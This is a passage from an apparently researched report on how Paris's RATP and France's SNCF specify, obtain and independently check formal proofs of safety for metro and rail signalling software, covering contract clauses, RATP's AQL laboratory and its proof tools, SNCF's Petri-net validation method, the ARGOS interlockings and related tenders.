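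4. Deliverables. The Supplier shall deliver the properties in formal notation, the model, all lemmas, and a list that marks each proof obligation as proved, false or undecided. It shall deliver a counterexample for each false obligation. An undecided obligation counts as not proved.
5. Tool evidence. The Supplier shall show that the model matches the delivered software, by means of two independently developed translators or an equally strong check. A program separate from the proof engine shall check the record of each proof.
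6. Access. From the first test version onwards, the Supplier shall give the Buyer the source code, models and configuration data in a form that tools can process. The Buyer and its contractors may use them, in confidence, to verify and maintain the system for as long as it remains in service.
7. Changes. Before any change to the software or data enters service, the Supplier shall repeat every proof on the new version and explain each change to a property, an assumption or a lemma.

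The requirement on tools follows the process that Chartier described in 2007. RATP used two translators to turn the same interlocking into two models, and a proof engine then had to show that the models behaved identically. If one translator had dropped a condition, the comparison would have failed. The engine also logged each proof, and a separate checker verified the log. Both translators can still misinterpret the original language in the same way, so this evidence reduces but does not remove the risk of a false proof.

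Article 62 of the directive, headed *Test reports, certification and other means of proof*, allows a buyer to ask for a certificate for the proof tool from an independent assessment body. If the buyer names a particular body, it must also accept certificates from equivalent bodies. RATP therefore could not insist that only its own laboratory certify a supplier's tool.

Judging by Bonvoisin's figures, repeating every proof after each change is less expensive than it sounds, which could help a buyer answer a supplier who calls the requirement disproportionate. The figures come from the operator, though, and concern proofs that RATP carried out itself. He reports that the first proof costs about as much as conventional validation, mainly because engineers must adapt the tools to the supplier's software. Later versions cost much less because engineers can rerun the same proofs. Overall, he reports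 that replacing validation tests with proof cut the validation workload by roughly 25%. A supplier that changes its programming language or design tool would lose much of this saving.

The third item is the weakest part of the clause, because a supplier with a thorough test campaign could claim that its tests are equivalent, and the buyer would have to explain why they are not. The requirement to cover every input sequence helps, because no practical test campaign could meet it. But the buyer needs someone who can make this argument during the tender, before any software exists to examine.

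### What Paris tenders ask for now

Public notices contain little evidence of whether RATP still asks for proof. The 2024 TED notice does not mention it, but the detailed requirements were in a separate technical specification. The contract was also for two systems that control and display signalling, not for an interlocking. RATP received two tenders and awarded the work to Eiffage Energie Systèmes for €925,530.

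The Grand Paris Express, a group of new metro lines around Paris, has its own tenders. BOAMP's *Fourniture et Installation des Équipements Façade de Quai* (2024), a notice in the French official bulletin of public contracts, covers platform doors on two sections of line 15. It leaves much of the detail to an annex and has no bearing on how the lines' signalling suppliers must demonstrate safety.

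Recent signalling contracts refer to RATP's specifications instead of setting out their content. Rail Business Daily (2025) reports that Hitachi Rail will supply trackside CBTC equipment for line 12 "based on RATP's technical specifications". Global Railway Review's *Alstom to deliver CBTC system for Paris metro line 8 modernisation* reports that Alstom will provide on-board equipment for line 8 that complies with the OCTYS framework. Megaproject adds that the equipment meets international safety and cybersecurity standards. Railway Gazette reports that Siemens will convert line 13 to driverless operation, with an optional maintenance agreement of up to 30 years. None of these reports mentions formal proof, but trade news would be unlikely to describe such a requirement even if the contract contained one.

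If RATP requires proof, the obligation is more likely to be in the OCTYS specifications or in the conditions for approving a product. RATP opened such an approval process in April 2026 (*Processus de qualification du produit OCTYS 2030*, 2026). In the TED notice, RATP offers to send a copy of the signed contract, with legally protected secrets blacked out, to anyone who asks in writing. A similar request about lines 8, 12 or 13 could show whether RATP requires proof.

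A neutral proof requirement would exclude fewer of RATP's usual bidders today than it would have in 2001. Alstom and Siemens have long experience with the B method, and Hitachi Rail has taken over the signalling businesses of Ansaldo and Thales, the two firms that received RATP's proof tool. These takeovers have also reduced the number of potential bidders from four to three.

RATP has changed what it buys for its newer interlockings, known as PHPI, which combine relays with electronics. RATP developed the concept itself, and BidSonar (2025) describes a process for approving firms to make the cabinets and circuit boards from an industrial file. These manufacturers have no signalling logic of their own to prove. Bonvoisin planned to use formal proof to demonstrate that the interlockings are safe, and under this arrangement RATP, as the designer, would be responsible for providing the proof.

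## Checking the supplier's software in-house: RATP's laboratory and tools

A right to inspect a supplier's software is of little use to a buyer with nobody able to analyse it. RATP has had such people for more than thirty years, in a software assessment laboratory called AQL. Dmitrieva, who worked there, says it was founded in 1990, while Blanc and Ordioni date it to the end of the 1980s and the SACEM project.

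### A small laboratory in a large company

AQL had 30 people in 2014, half of them engineers or PhDs and half technicians. That was roughly one in 1,800 of RATP's approximately 55,000 employees. By 2019 the laboratory had 25 people.

The laboratory's staff assess safety-critical software together with its configuration data. Most of this software is for train control and interlocking, but they also cover smaller systems such as platform doors. They read the supplier's safety case and do their own analysis wherever they think the supplier's method is weak. Much of this work is conventional, such as reviewing code by hand and checking whether the supplier's tests covered enough of it. They also compare each level of the design with the next, from the system specification down to the executable program. They run their own tests on a bench that connects real equipment to a simulated railway,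 and their proofs on servers with a terabyte of memory.

Because the laboratory usually starts only after the supplier's validation, it spends little time on faults that the supplier would have found anyway, but anything it does find threatens the opening date. The laboratory can work on a proof earlier, while the supplier is still testing. As Benaissa and three RATP colleagues point out in the conference volume *Reliability, Safety, and Security of Railway Systems*, edited by Lecomte, Pinger and Romanovsky (2016), a proof does not depend on the supplier's tests.

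Bonvoisin explains that French law requires an independent assessor to judge whether the system conforms to the regulations, the standards and the state of the art, and reaches the intended level of safety. RATP also kept its own assessment because, after its experience with earlier systems, it wanted to "make up its own mind".

RATP's engineers and the independent assessor also differ in what they can demand of the supplier. The assessor has to accept any approved combination of techniques, even one without proof. But if RATP's engineers can show the supplier a sequence of inputs that leads to a collision, the supplier has to deal with it, whatever techniques it used.

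AQL is independent of the supplier but not of RATP, which wants the line to open. RATP is accordingly accredited as a "type C" inspection body under the ISO 17020 standard, a class for inspectors whose own organisation has a stake in what they inspect. Such a body must keep inspection separate from its other work, and it may serve outside clients. AQL has worked for Stockholm's public transport authority and for a large American city that RATP does not name.

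### A proof tool for suppliers that did not use B

Prover Certifier, the tool RATP commissioned for suppliers that did not use B, came from the Swedish company Prover Technology. According to CLEARSY's *Formal verification of RATP interlocking systems*, work on the interlockings began in November 2007, with AQL as the client. The team built a set of tools for Thales's computer-based interlockings around Prover Technology's existing proof engine, iLock Verifier. Trials followed on data from lines 3bis and 11.

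Line 3bis is a four-station line in the east of Paris. In *Industrialising A Proof-based Verification Approach Of Computerised Interlocking Systems*, Behnia, Mammar and colleagues (2008) set out to prove that its interlocking, which was already in service, could not cause a derailment or a collision. An interlocking has no variable for "collision", so they first refined the two hazards into properties of its inputs and outputs, then wrote these in the engine's language and proved them. They also extended the engine to produce certified proofs, which a supplier could use instead of tests to qualify an interlocking for SIL 4.

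Behnia and colleagues wanted to replace tests mainly because of their cost. They write that decades of experience show intensive testing to be very safe but very expensive. RATP's engineers drew a different lesson from SACEM, where tests had missed dangerous faults. The line 3bis study is evidence that a team can prove the safety of an existing interlocking, but not that testing had left that interlocking unsafe.

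Thales used the finished tool for its interlockings, and Ansaldo used it for the zone controller of line 3. A chapter by Mota, Dmitrieva and colleagues (2014), *Safety demonstration for a rail signaling application in nominal and degraded modes*, describes the process that Thales and RATP used. Benaissa and colleagues list six interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12, with 317 routes in total, whose safety demonstration relied partly on Prover Certifier.

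The work also made RATP less dependent on Thales. After a transfer of skills in 2011, RATP could adapt the interlocking to a new site, validate it and assess it without the supplier, although the product remained proprietary.

Dmitrieva's slides list AQL as the independent assessor of the proof tools, but AQL was also the client for them and later used them. It was independent of the programmers at Prover Technology but had a clear interest in a favourable result. A buyer that copies RATP would do better to have an outside body assess the tools.

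Prover Certifier, like Atelier B, is a tool that RATP helped create and that later became available to other railways. Prover Technology sells it, and Rail Engineer describes it as a sign-off tool that produces the safety evidence for one location.

### PERF: turning a program into a formal model

The projects with Ansaldo and Thales led RATP to think it could prove properties of finished software without changing how the supplier worked. It tested this in a successful feasibility study on line 5's on-board software. Since 2010, AQL has carried out such proofs itself, using a method it calls PERF ("Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model").

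The first step is to translate the supplier's software into HLL, a language that RATP helped to create. In HLL, every variable stands for an endless stream of values, one for each cycle of the program. The small interlocking from the first section, with r for "route locked" and m for "points moving", would look like this:

```
I(r) := FALSE;
X(r) := (request & ~command & ~m) # (r & ~release);
I(m) := FALSE;
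X(m) := (command & ~r) # (m & ~finished);
```

"I" gives the value in the first cycle and "X" the value in the next one. The symbols ~, & and # mean "not", "and" and "or". The safety property is one more line, ~(r & m).

AQL has translators for two versions of SCADE and for C and Ada. B was harder to add because it describes a sequence of actions, while HLL only relates values to each other and has no loops. Halchin, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of Formal Models Transformation through Animation*, show the difference with a routine that works out a train's new position. The line in their example has ten segments, each 30 units long, and a train at position 10 on segment 1 moves forward by 30. The B program adds the two numbers and gets 40, which is more than the length of a segment, so it subtracts 30 and puts the train at position 10 on segment 2. A loop repeats the subtraction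 for longer distances. In HLL, the translator has to write out every possible pass of the loop, each with a condition that leaves the numbers unchanged once the train has reached the right segment.

A mistake in the translation could make unsafe software look safe. Halchin and colleagues therefore ran the B and HLL versions of the routine in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, and confirmed that they gave the same result. They also used the proof assistant to work on the general translation rules, since one matching example is little evidence that other programs are translated correctly.

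### Writing the properties and the assumptions

The engineers next write down the properties the software must have. Properties close to the code are easier to prove, but proving them gives less assurance of safety. In one of Dmitrieva's examples from line 13, the component that detects a train rolling backwards must set its outputs to fixed default values if any of its inputs is out of range. AQL can prove this without modelling trains or track, but somebody still has to check that the requirement is the right one. The property "points never move under an approaching train" concerns the danger much more directly, but to prove it the engineers must also describe how trains and signals behave.

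Writing a property can expose a problem before any proof begins. Another requirement from line 13 sets the direction of travel. If the driver is in cab A, cab A leads, unless the driver has ordered a reversal. If no cab is active, the software keeps the last direction. Under the specification, cab A should lead when the system starts, but the code began with cab B. The engineer noted the conflict in a comment and gave the model the value from the code. That was a reasonable way to continue, but without the comment, the proof would have succeeded with no record of the conflict. Dmitrieva does not mention whether the difference was dangerous.

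The proof also needs assumptions about the outside world, or the tool will report accidents that cannot happen. Blanc and Ordioni give several from a study of the zone controller's train-tracking function: trains do not reverse, no train is short enough to disappear in a gap between track sensors, and points do not move under a train. The interlocking is responsible for the last of these, so the proof of the zone controller depends on another proof about a different product, possibly from another supplier. Benaissa and colleagues count the explicit list of such conditions for safe use that PERF produces as a benefit, but the list protects passengers only if someone checks that each condition holds.

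### The proof engine and its results

Before the proof starts, a program called an expander rewrites the HLL model as statements about single bits. The tools also check that the model makes sense, for example that no calculation exceeds the range of its variable. The proof engine then looks for a case that violates the property.

The engine uses k-induction, a stronger version of ordinary induction. In the first section, ordinary induction could not prove that a counter running from 0 to 10 never reads 12, because the property allows 11, and 12 would come next. With k-induction, the engine assumes that the property has held for several cycles in a row. If it assumes two, a counterexample would have to run 10, 11, 12, which is impossible because the counter returns to 0 after 10. Once the engine has also checked that the property holds in the first two cycles, the proof is complete without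 the engineer having to supply a lemma.

To prove that the counter never reads 15, the engine must assume five cycles, because it has to trace the chain back from 14 to 11 and find that nothing leads to 11. Each further cycle makes the formula larger, and sometimes no number of cycles is enough. If states that the program never reaches in practice form a loop, the engine would keep finding false alarms, and an engineer would have to rule those states out with a lemma.

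When the engine finds a counterexample, the engineer replays it to find the cause. The software may be unsafe, the property may be too strict, an assumption about the outside world may be missing, or AQL's own model may be wrong. When Blanc and Ordioni's team rewrote a specification in HLL, failed proofs exposed mistranslations and typing errors. Someone who understands both the tool and the railway has to tell these causes apart. If the engineer wrongly decides that a scenario is impossible and adds an assumption to exclude it, a real fault will go undetected.

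If the proof succeeds, a separate program checks the engine's record of it, as in RATP's earlier interlocking proofs. A proof engine is a complicated program built for speed and may contain errors, while the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. RATP duplicates the expander as well as the translator, so comparing the two models can expose errors in either tool.

Checking a proof does not show how much of the program it covers. A property about the brakes may depend on only a small part of the code, and its proof would hold whatever the rest contained. Benaissa and colleagues were developing a tool to show which variables each proof relied on. It would help engineers find code that no property covers, and assumptions so strong that the proof hardly uses the code.

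### What AQL needs from the supplier, and where PERF struggles

PERF requires the source code or the design models, in the same version as the delivered software. AQL must use them unmodified. Halchin and colleagues list this as a condition for the source code, since a proof of an altered program might not hold for the original. The specifications are just as necessary because the properties to be proved come from them. The contract should also give the buyer access to the supplier's engineers, who can say whether a counterexample is possible in practice, and require the supplier to correct confirmed faults.

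How well PERF works depends heavily on the supplier's choice of language. AQL's translators for C and Ada work poorly on handwritten code because they accept only part of each language and suit the regular patterns of generated code. For each of lines 5 and 9, the on-board software appears to include about 175,000 lines of handwritten C alongside large SCADE models. PERF does not apply to C++ or Java programs that use inheritance or create objects as they run.

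Handwritten code can sometimes be checked too. AQL used PERF on a radio block centre, the trackside computer that sends movement authorities to trains on a main line, for the owner of the French rail network. The program had about 150,000 lines of handwritten Ada. One property required the software to have recorded the track ahead as free before a train changes to fully supervised running. AQL gave its client an expert opinion on the software rather than a full safety assessment.

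Size is the other main difficulty. AQL's first proofs dealt with interlockings, which consist mostly of yes-or-no equations. Train control also involves speeds, distances and long lists of trains, which make the formulas far larger. Blanc and Ordioni report that the engine may stall on complex functions and that the cause is hard to find. In their train-tracking study, the model of the function had 2,805 lines, and another 2,585 described the trains and track. In June 2019, working on a simplified track layout, the team had proved some properties but was still analysing counterexamples. They presented the study as research into whether RATP could prove such high-level properties at all.

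According to *B-PERFect*, a paper on extending PERF to software developed in B, RATP assesses all safety-critical systems before they enter service on its network, but uses PERF only "whenever possible", so AQL still needs its conventional methods. PERF did not cover software developed in B, which Halchin and colleagues estimate is half of the embedded software that suppliers develop. Even with the supplier's own proofs, engineers have to review by hand whether the formal specification is right. With a translator from B to HLL, AQL could prove safety properties of the program directly. In 2019, RATP was turning a prototype of this translator into a working tool.

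### OVADO and the configuration data

A proof of the generic software depends on the data for each line being right. In the train-tracking study, Blanc and Ordioni avoided repeating the proof for every layout by replacing the actual track with rules that any layout must follow. One rule was that each set of points lies on only one track section. A proof based on these rules applies to every line whose data obey them, and the team confirmed that the data of lines 1 and 5 did.

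RATP checks such rules with another tool, OVADO. Configuration data do not change from one cycle to the next, so the check needs no induction. An engineer writes each rule in the language of the B method, and OVADO evaluates it for every item in the data. If a table places points P7 on both section T12 and section T13, the rule about points fails, and the engineer can look up the faulty entries. A person could do the same check by hand, but a line has thousands of entries, and the whole check must be repeated whenever they change.

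OVADO also checks the data after the supplier's tool has converted it from spreadsheets and similar files into the compact form that the on-board or trackside computer reads. For a distance of 1,250 metres, the tool might write 12,500 centimetres instead of 125,000. The train would then receive a wrong distance even though the original table was correct. OVADO compares the converted data with the conversion rules, so AQL does not have to trust the supplier's tool.

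If a surveyor measures a distance wrongly but the figure is consistent with the rest of the data, it passes every rule and neither check can reveal the error. Only a measurement on the track will show it.

Bonvoisin explains that RATP had built separate data-checking tools for SACEM and Météor, and that these were very difficult to maintain. RATP first intended OVADO for line 13 alone, then redesigned it in 2009 to work on any project. By 2016 it had used OVADO on lines 1, 3, 5 and 9. CLEARSY claims in *Formal methods for validating parameterization data* (2020) that it developed the first formal tool for data validation in 2005, on an order from RATP. That order may have been for the line 13 tool. CLEARSY lists SNCF, Siemens, Alstom and Thales among the later users of its services, so this kind of checking has spread to another operator and to suppliers.

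### The faults that RATP reports

Bonvoisin makes the strongest claim for PERF, writing that each time RATP used it, it revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed and that the supplier could correct before the system entered service. Three years later, Blanc and Ordioni make much the same claim, calling it "100 % sure" that formal methods will find problems.

Benaissa and colleagues give two examples. On one major project, PERF revealed at least 200 "potentially unsafe" bugs. On another, AQL found a dangerous bug in on-board equipment 15 days before deployment. The supplier wrote a correction, and AQL repeated its proofs on the new version. The new proofs confirmed that the correction worked and had caused no new violation of the proved properties. They took much less time than the supplier needed to repeat its tests, and the equipment went into service on the planned date.

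Both examples come from RATP, but the second is more convincing because the supplier changed its software two weeks before the deadline, which it would hardly have done for a false alarm. The figure of 200 bugs is harder to interpret. Benaissa and colleagues do not name the project or sort the bugs by severity, and "potentially unsafe" could include faults that would cause an accident only if another protection also failed. The 200 might also include several counterexamples with the same cause.

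If Bonvoisin's claim is literally true, validation under the European standards regularly let unsafe faults through in software meant for SIL 4. This would matter to every railway that relies on tests. But RATP's engineers may use "unsafe" for any violation of a safety property, however unlikely the circumstances. Benaissa and colleagues conclude more cautiously that formal verification revealed "at least as many errors" as unit testing. Even a method that only equalled unit testing would be useful to a buyer, because the buyer can apply it without the supplier's help.

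### What the checking costs

RATP's engineers estimate a saving of roughly 25% but do not say how many software versions it covers. The saving depends on that number, because the first proof costs about as much as conventional validation and only later proofs are cheaper.

Suppose the first validation costs 100 with either method, and each of four later updates costs 50 with conventional tests, for a conventional total of 300. If formal proof saves 25% overall, its total is 225. Subtracting 100 for the first validation leaves 125 for the four updates, or about 31 each. The next table uses the same costs and changes only the number of updates.

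| Updates | Conventional tests | Proof | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 150 | 131 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 300 | 225 | 25% |
| 10 | 600 | 413 | 31% |

Under these assumptions, a buyer that never changes its software saves nothing. But signalling software usually goes through several versions before a line opens, and more when the operator extends the line or buys new trains, so it is realistic to expect repeated proofs.

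The 25% applies when proof replaces validation tests. In Paris, the supplier normally still does its own validation, presumably including it in the price, and AQL's assessment comes on top of that. PERF may make RATP's second check cheaper than a manual one, but a buyer that had no second check before would have a new expense, and the benefit would be the faults the check finds.

The figure also does not appear to include the cost of developing the tools or keeping a laboratory running between projects. RATP could spread these costs over many purchases. By 2016 it had installed 15 computer-based interlockings and five CBTC systems, with several more projects under way. A city that buys one signalling system every thirty years could not keep 25 specialists busy and would have to hire a firm such as ClearSy, or AQL itself.

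### Views from outside RATP

Breton and Fonteneau, of the French software firm Systerel, are less confident about costs. They write that cost still limits the use of formal methods in safety-critical industries. They describe cheaper verification after the first use as a "hope", and set out to investigate how to achieve it. Systerel sells its own proof engine, so it has a reason to present proof as affordable. Their caution suggests that other users should not count on the same saving as RATP, though it does not refute RATP's figure, which comes from a buyer with its own staff and a long series of similar projects.

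AQL's outside clients are some evidence that others value its work. Stockholm's transport authority asked AQL to evaluate the process and tools behind its interlocking proofs, and the American authority had AQL assess interlockings written in a different language from those in Paris. But the fact that these clients paid for AQL's expertise does not confirm the number of bugs or the savings that RATP reports.

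RATP has also tried to avoid depending on a single toolmaker. It published the definition of HLL and invited other users, toolmakers and academics to develop the language with it. In 2019, Blanc and Ordioni listed three available proof tools, from Prover Technology, Systerel and the French firm SafeRiver. Prover Technology still supports HLL in its products. If one of these firms raised its prices or closed, RATP could move its models and properties to another firm's tool. It could not do this with B, because it relied on Atelier B alone.

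## Keeping the specification in the buyer's hands: SNCF's interlockings

RATP's laboratory analyses software that a supplier has already written. A buyer can also start earlier, by writing the signalling rules itself in a notation a computer can execute, proving them safe, and having suppliers build equipment that runs them. SNCF, the French national railway, has worked towards this since at least 2002. Two of its engineers, Marc Antoni and Nadia Ammad, developed the method of proof.

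Antoni and Ammad (2008) write in *Formal validation method and tools for French computerized railway interlocking systems* that SNCF had to put every interlocking on the national network into service, but the checks before opening were slow and gave uneven results. Tight budgets and more complex equipment threatened to reduce what the checks covered, just as SNCF was planning to renew its interlockings across the country.

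### Why more testing would not help

SNCF had already filed a patent application for a solution in June 2006. The application, *Procédé de validation d'un système de contrôle/commande* (Ammad, Maillot and Antoni, 2007), gives two reasons why tests cannot prove an interlocking safe. First, there are far too many possible sequences of events to test them all, so the validation team has to choose among them. Second, simulator tests and track trials run under different conditions, especially of timing. For example, two sensors that change half a second apart on the simulator may change together on the line. The inventors conclude that no amount of testing can produce a complete proof, and that trying to get close to one is what makes validation so slow and expensive.

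They respond by restricting the system so that it can be checked exhaustively. The interlocking handles one event at a time, and any event that arrives in the meantime waits in a queue. Each task must end in one of a finite number of "stabilised" states, and the next task can begin only from such a state.

The restriction would prevent the fault in the first section's interlocking, which went wrong only when a request and a command arrived in the same cycle. If the machine deals with the request first, the command fails because the route is locked, and if it deals with the command first, the request fails because the points are moving. SNCF's design makes the machine keep the two signals apart instead of assuming that they will be. The proof then depends on the part of the software that manages the queue, and on events never waiting so long that the response comes too late. Ammad and her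 co-inventors admit that their conditions may seem to contradict the idea of a real-time system.

### One of SNCF's rules

*SNCF Model Reduction* (Banci, 2004), a report from the Italian research institute ISTI–CNR, describes a specification that SNCF had drawn as state diagrams. The report includes SNCF's rules for setting a route. A route can form only if all its points lie in the right position and no other route already starts at certain signals. The rule is the same everywhere, but the list of signals depends on the layout. In Banci's example, route 11–45 requires that no route starts at signal 21 or 36, and route 36–4 requires that none starts at signal 11 or 21. Whichever of these two routes forms first therefore blocks the other.

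Antoni and Ammad's 2008 method uses interpreted Petri nets instead of state diagrams. A Petri net has places, which can hold tokens, and transitions, which can fire only when every place that feeds them holds a token. In an interpreted Petri net, the transitions also respond to inputs from the railway and send commands to it. For example, the transition "set route 11–45" could need tokens in three places: "route requested", "signal 21 unused" and "signal 36 unused". If a route already starts at signal 36, the third place is empty and the transition cannot fire.

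The patent application sets out how to check a system of this kind.

1. Engineers list the feared events, such as two conflicting routes set together.
2. They choose an initial stable state.
3. They simulate one external event and record the stable state that results.
4. They repeat this for every event in every stable state, until no combination is left.

If a simulation reaches a feared event, they stop and reject the system. If an event leads to no stable state, they raise an alert.

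Suppose an interlocking has only the two routes above and drops any request it cannot grant. It has three stable states: no route set, 11–45 set, and 36–4 set. There are four events, a request and a release for each route, so the engineers need 12 simulations. A request for 36–4 while 11–45 is set fails because a route already starts at signal 11. None of the other 11 simulations sets both routes, so the proof is complete. If someone had left signal 11 off the list for route 36–4, the request for 36–4 would have succeeded while 11–45 was set, and the search would have stopped at a feared event.

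This search visits only states that the system can reach, so engineers do not need to find lemmas to rule out impossible ones, as they sometimes do with RATP's proof engine. But it has to visit every reachable state, and a station with 30 routes that do not conflict with each other has about a billion combinations of set and unset routes, even without counting the points or the trains. Ammad and her colleagues suggest simulating subsets of the states and limiting the software to functions that the operating rules allow. Simulating subsets is sound only if nothing outside a subset can affect what happens inside it.

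### What SNCF proves and what the supplier still has to show

The 2008 paper presents the method as a proof of both the specification and the real software that implements it. This claim is stronger than the one the B method supports for an abstract model, because the simulator sends its events to the actual machine. The proof is also meant to show that the interlocking has no unnecessary conditions, which can make it refuse routes without reason. Most safety proofs would pass such an interlocking because it is safe, even though it delays trains.

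According to Antoni and Ammad, the method replaces all the indoor checks but none of the outdoor ones. Staff presumably still have to check on site, for example, that the cable labelled "points 7" leads to points 7.

The software in the patent application has several layers. The lower layers read the inputs, manage the queue of events and run an interpreter. The signalling rules sit above these as graphs, which the interpreter executes directly. The graphs use a language close to that of signalling, so the interlocking's staff can understand and even change them without learning the underlying language.

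The application describes these layers by what they do rather than by who builds them. A railway that wants to own its rules would naturally divide the contract just below the graphs. SNCF would write and prove the graphs, and the supplier would provide the computer, the event manager and the interpreter. The supplier's part would still matter a great deal for safety, because an interpreter that treated an "and" as an "or" would make a correct rule dangerous. Exhaustive simulation on the real machine should expose an error like that, but it is much less likely to expose one that appears only after a hardware fault or months of continuous running. For those errors, the supplier needs the usual SIL 4 evidence.

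Antoni did not think such evidence could show software to be correct. In *Practical formal validation method for interlocking systems* (2011), Antoni and Ammad ask whether the industry has "finally recognized" that nobody can deliver absolute numerical safety targets for software. They argue that the methods in the CENELEC standard lead only to a "probability" concerning unsafe failure rates.

Relays wear out, so an engineer can count failures across thousands of them and estimate a rate. Software does not wear out; a program either contains a given fault or does not, and the fault appears whenever the right inputs arrive. As CENELEC acknowledges in its own standard, a supplier that follows every recommended technique has made faults less likely but has not established that this particular program is free of them.

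SNCF's own method only partly avoids this difficulty, because it depends on the list of feared events. If an engineer forgets one, the search can finish without raising an alarm. But another person can repeat the result and criticise the list, so the method offers more than a record of having followed a process.

There is little evidence of how the method performed in practice. The 2008 summary lists less testing time, lower costs and better coverage as "expected" advantages. The summary of a 2009 journal article with the same title, *Formal Validation Method and Tools for French Computerized Railway Interlocking Systems*, still refers to expected advantages. Neither summary names an interlocking that SNCF put into service based on such a proof.

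### The signalling workshop

In 2018, SNCF Réseau, the group's infrastructure manager, asked for proposals for a new tool, the Atelier Métier Signalisation (AMS, roughly "signalling engineers' workshop"). CEA List's *CEA and Systerel* (2020) describes AMS as software for specifying computer-based interlockings and validating them formally. In June 2019, SNCF Réseau accepted a joint proposal from Systerel and CEA List, a French public research institute.

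CEA List and Systerel planned the work in three phases. They first built the modelling part on Papyrus, CEA List's existing modelling tool. This part lets SNCF Réseau describe how an interlocking behaves, import a site's parameters from its partners, and generate the model of that site automatically. Banci's example is divided in the same way, with a general rule that stays fixed and a list of signals that changes. Systerel was then to add formal verification and an editor for track plans. With a simulator from CEA List, a signalling engineer could replay the conditions under which a safety property fails and then correct the specification.

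With this tool, the engineers would find an error in a rule before any supplier had built anything. They could then correct it by editing a model instead of changing equipment that is about to enter service.

CEA List also announced that all of the source code would be openly available by 2023. RATP had depended on a single toolmaker for Atelier B, and open code would spare SNCF Réseau that dependence.

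It is unclear whether SNCF Réseau used the workshop for ARGOS, its new generation of interlockings. That was clearly the intention in November 2020, when CEA List wrote that the workshop "will" help SNCF Réseau reduce the time and cost of developing them. Neither SNCF's own description of ARGOS nor the trade report on Alstom's first installation mentions the workshop. It may have shaped the specification without being mentioned publicly. It may also have arrived too late, since SNCF Réseau launched ARGOS in the same year as it asked for the workshop, and the formal verification was still to come at the end of 2020.

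### ARGOS

SNCF's *Our interlocking systems are going digital* reports a €90 million investment in the ARGOS innovation partnership and names three supplier groups: Alstom alone; Compagnie des Signaux, Systra and Eiffage Énergie Systèmes; and Hitachi Rail GTS France, INEO SCLE Ferroviaire and SNIC Signalisation. CEA List's announcement gives a different list, which includes Siemens but not Compagnie des Signaux. SNCF is the better authority on its own partners, though the list may also have changed after 2020.

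A common specification should help when three groups develop equipment for the same network. If each group interpreted the French signalling rules for itself, SNCF would have three interpretations to check, and the same layout might behave differently in two stations. With one specification, SNCF can check the rules once and then check only that each product follows them.

ARGOS entered service on 23 November 2025 on 20 km of line between Réding and Saverne, in eastern France. SNCF calls this line the first in the country to adopt the technology. Global Railway Review instead calls Alstom's installation at Montbard, on nearly 30 km of line near Dijon, the first ARGOS interlocking, but gives no commissioning date. SNCF's account deserves more weight because the company owns both installations and gives an exact date for Réding–Saverne. Montbard was most likely Alstom's first ARGOS interlocking.

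SNCF reports that ARGOS cuts the cost of installing and maintaining signalling by 15% and shortens deployment from three years to two. With so little equipment in service, these figures must be largely forecasts. SNCF attributes the savings to industrial processes, standard components, a simpler architecture and better monitoring, but does not list formal specification as a cause.

SNCF does not mention formal proof in its description of ARGOS either. The request for the AMS shows that SNCF Réseau wanted its own staff to validate specifications formally, but not that it obliged Alstom or Hitachi to deliver a proof. Any such obligation would be in the partnership's technical documents. None of the published accounts of ARGOS refers to one, so an outsider cannot cite ARGOS as an example of a buyer requiring proof from its suppliers.

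SNCF has commissioned proofs elsewhere. CLEARSY's *Formal Validation and ERTMS Simulation* (2024) lists the line from Marseille to Ventimiglia, with work from 2023 to 2026, among the company's safety proofs of whole systems. CLEARSY says it can apply this kind of proof to specifications that nobody has implemented yet, and that the proof shows why the designers made a system as they did. The same list includes a proof of RATP's OCTYS design, which covered five metro lines and ran from 2020 to 2024. Both entries come from the contractor, but they suggest that buyers who own a specification are willing to pay an outside firm to prove it.

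### A 37-year contract for yard interlockings

SNCF Réseau is now buying a separate generation of interlockings for yards and sidings. It published the latest notice, *Poste d'Aiguillage Informatique pour Voies de Service (PAI-VS)* (2026), on 9 April 2026. It chose a competitive dialogue, in which the buyer discusses possible solutions with selected candidates before they submit final tenders. Up to five firms can take part. The contract is due to start in March 2027 and last 37 years, with an option for 32 years of maintenance.

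The notice does not mention formal proof. Some tender documents are restricted because they contain sensitive information, and candidates must sign a non-disclosure agreement. SNCF Réseau will also discuss the conditions of performance with candidates during the dialogue. The restricted documents could already contain a requirement for proof, or the parties could agree on one later, without the public knowing.

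The length of the contract makes ownership of the rules more valuable. Most of the engineers who write the specification in 2027 will have retired by 2064, and some of the suppliers may have merged or closed. If the rules exist only in a supplier's code, SNCF Réseau will depend on that supplier, or its successor, whenever it adds a siding. The notice also provides for a framework agreement that won't be reopened to competition. SNCF Réseau will therefore have little leverage to demand models or proofs after signature, and would do best to settle those requirements during the dialogue.

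### 4SECURail's offer to infrastructure managers

The European research project 4SECURail addressed the same problem for railways in general. In *Designing a Demonstrator of Formal Methods for Railways Infrastructure Managers*, Basile, ter Beek and colleagues consider a buyer with several suppliers. An ordinary customer can give one developer an informal document and sort out misunderstandings along the way. But an infrastructure manager needs equivalent products from different firms, so it is responsible for writing a precise specification and giving the same one to each firm.

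The project concentrated on standard interfaces, the agreed messages between pieces of equipment. Basile and colleagues point out that engineers can often prove each subsystem safe separately, but not that the subsystems work together. Suppose a radio block centre cannot shorten a train's movement authority until the interlocking cancels the route, and the interlocking cannot cancel the route until the radio block centre shortens the authority. No train is in danger, but both systems will wait for ever. A proof about either product alone would miss this deadlock, and if the products came from different suppliers, each supplier could reasonably say that its own was correct.

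The project proposed that the infrastructure manager should produce four things:

- a precise text in ordinary language, with diagrams and tables, which may serve as the legal document;
- a model that suppliers can run to check whether they have understood the text;
- a formal specification that the infrastructure manager can verify and maintain, and from which suppliers may generate code;
- a set of tests that have already passed on the models.

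This is more useful to a supplier than a text alone, but the supplier needs to know which to follow if the text and the formal model disagree. If the text takes precedence, the proof covers something other than what the supplier has agreed to build. If the model takes precedence, the contract depends on a document that most of the buyer's lawyers and managers cannot read. Basile and colleagues also warn that a correction to one model can affect all the others, and they caution against underestimating the effort of keeping the models consistent.

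To give managers the figures they lacked, the project team planned to measure how long engineers take to learn the methods and to compare their costs and benefits with those of a process without formal methods. The design paper leaves this analysis to future work and gives no estimates, so a buyer cannot use it to judge whether the investment would pay off.

### Control, staff and liability

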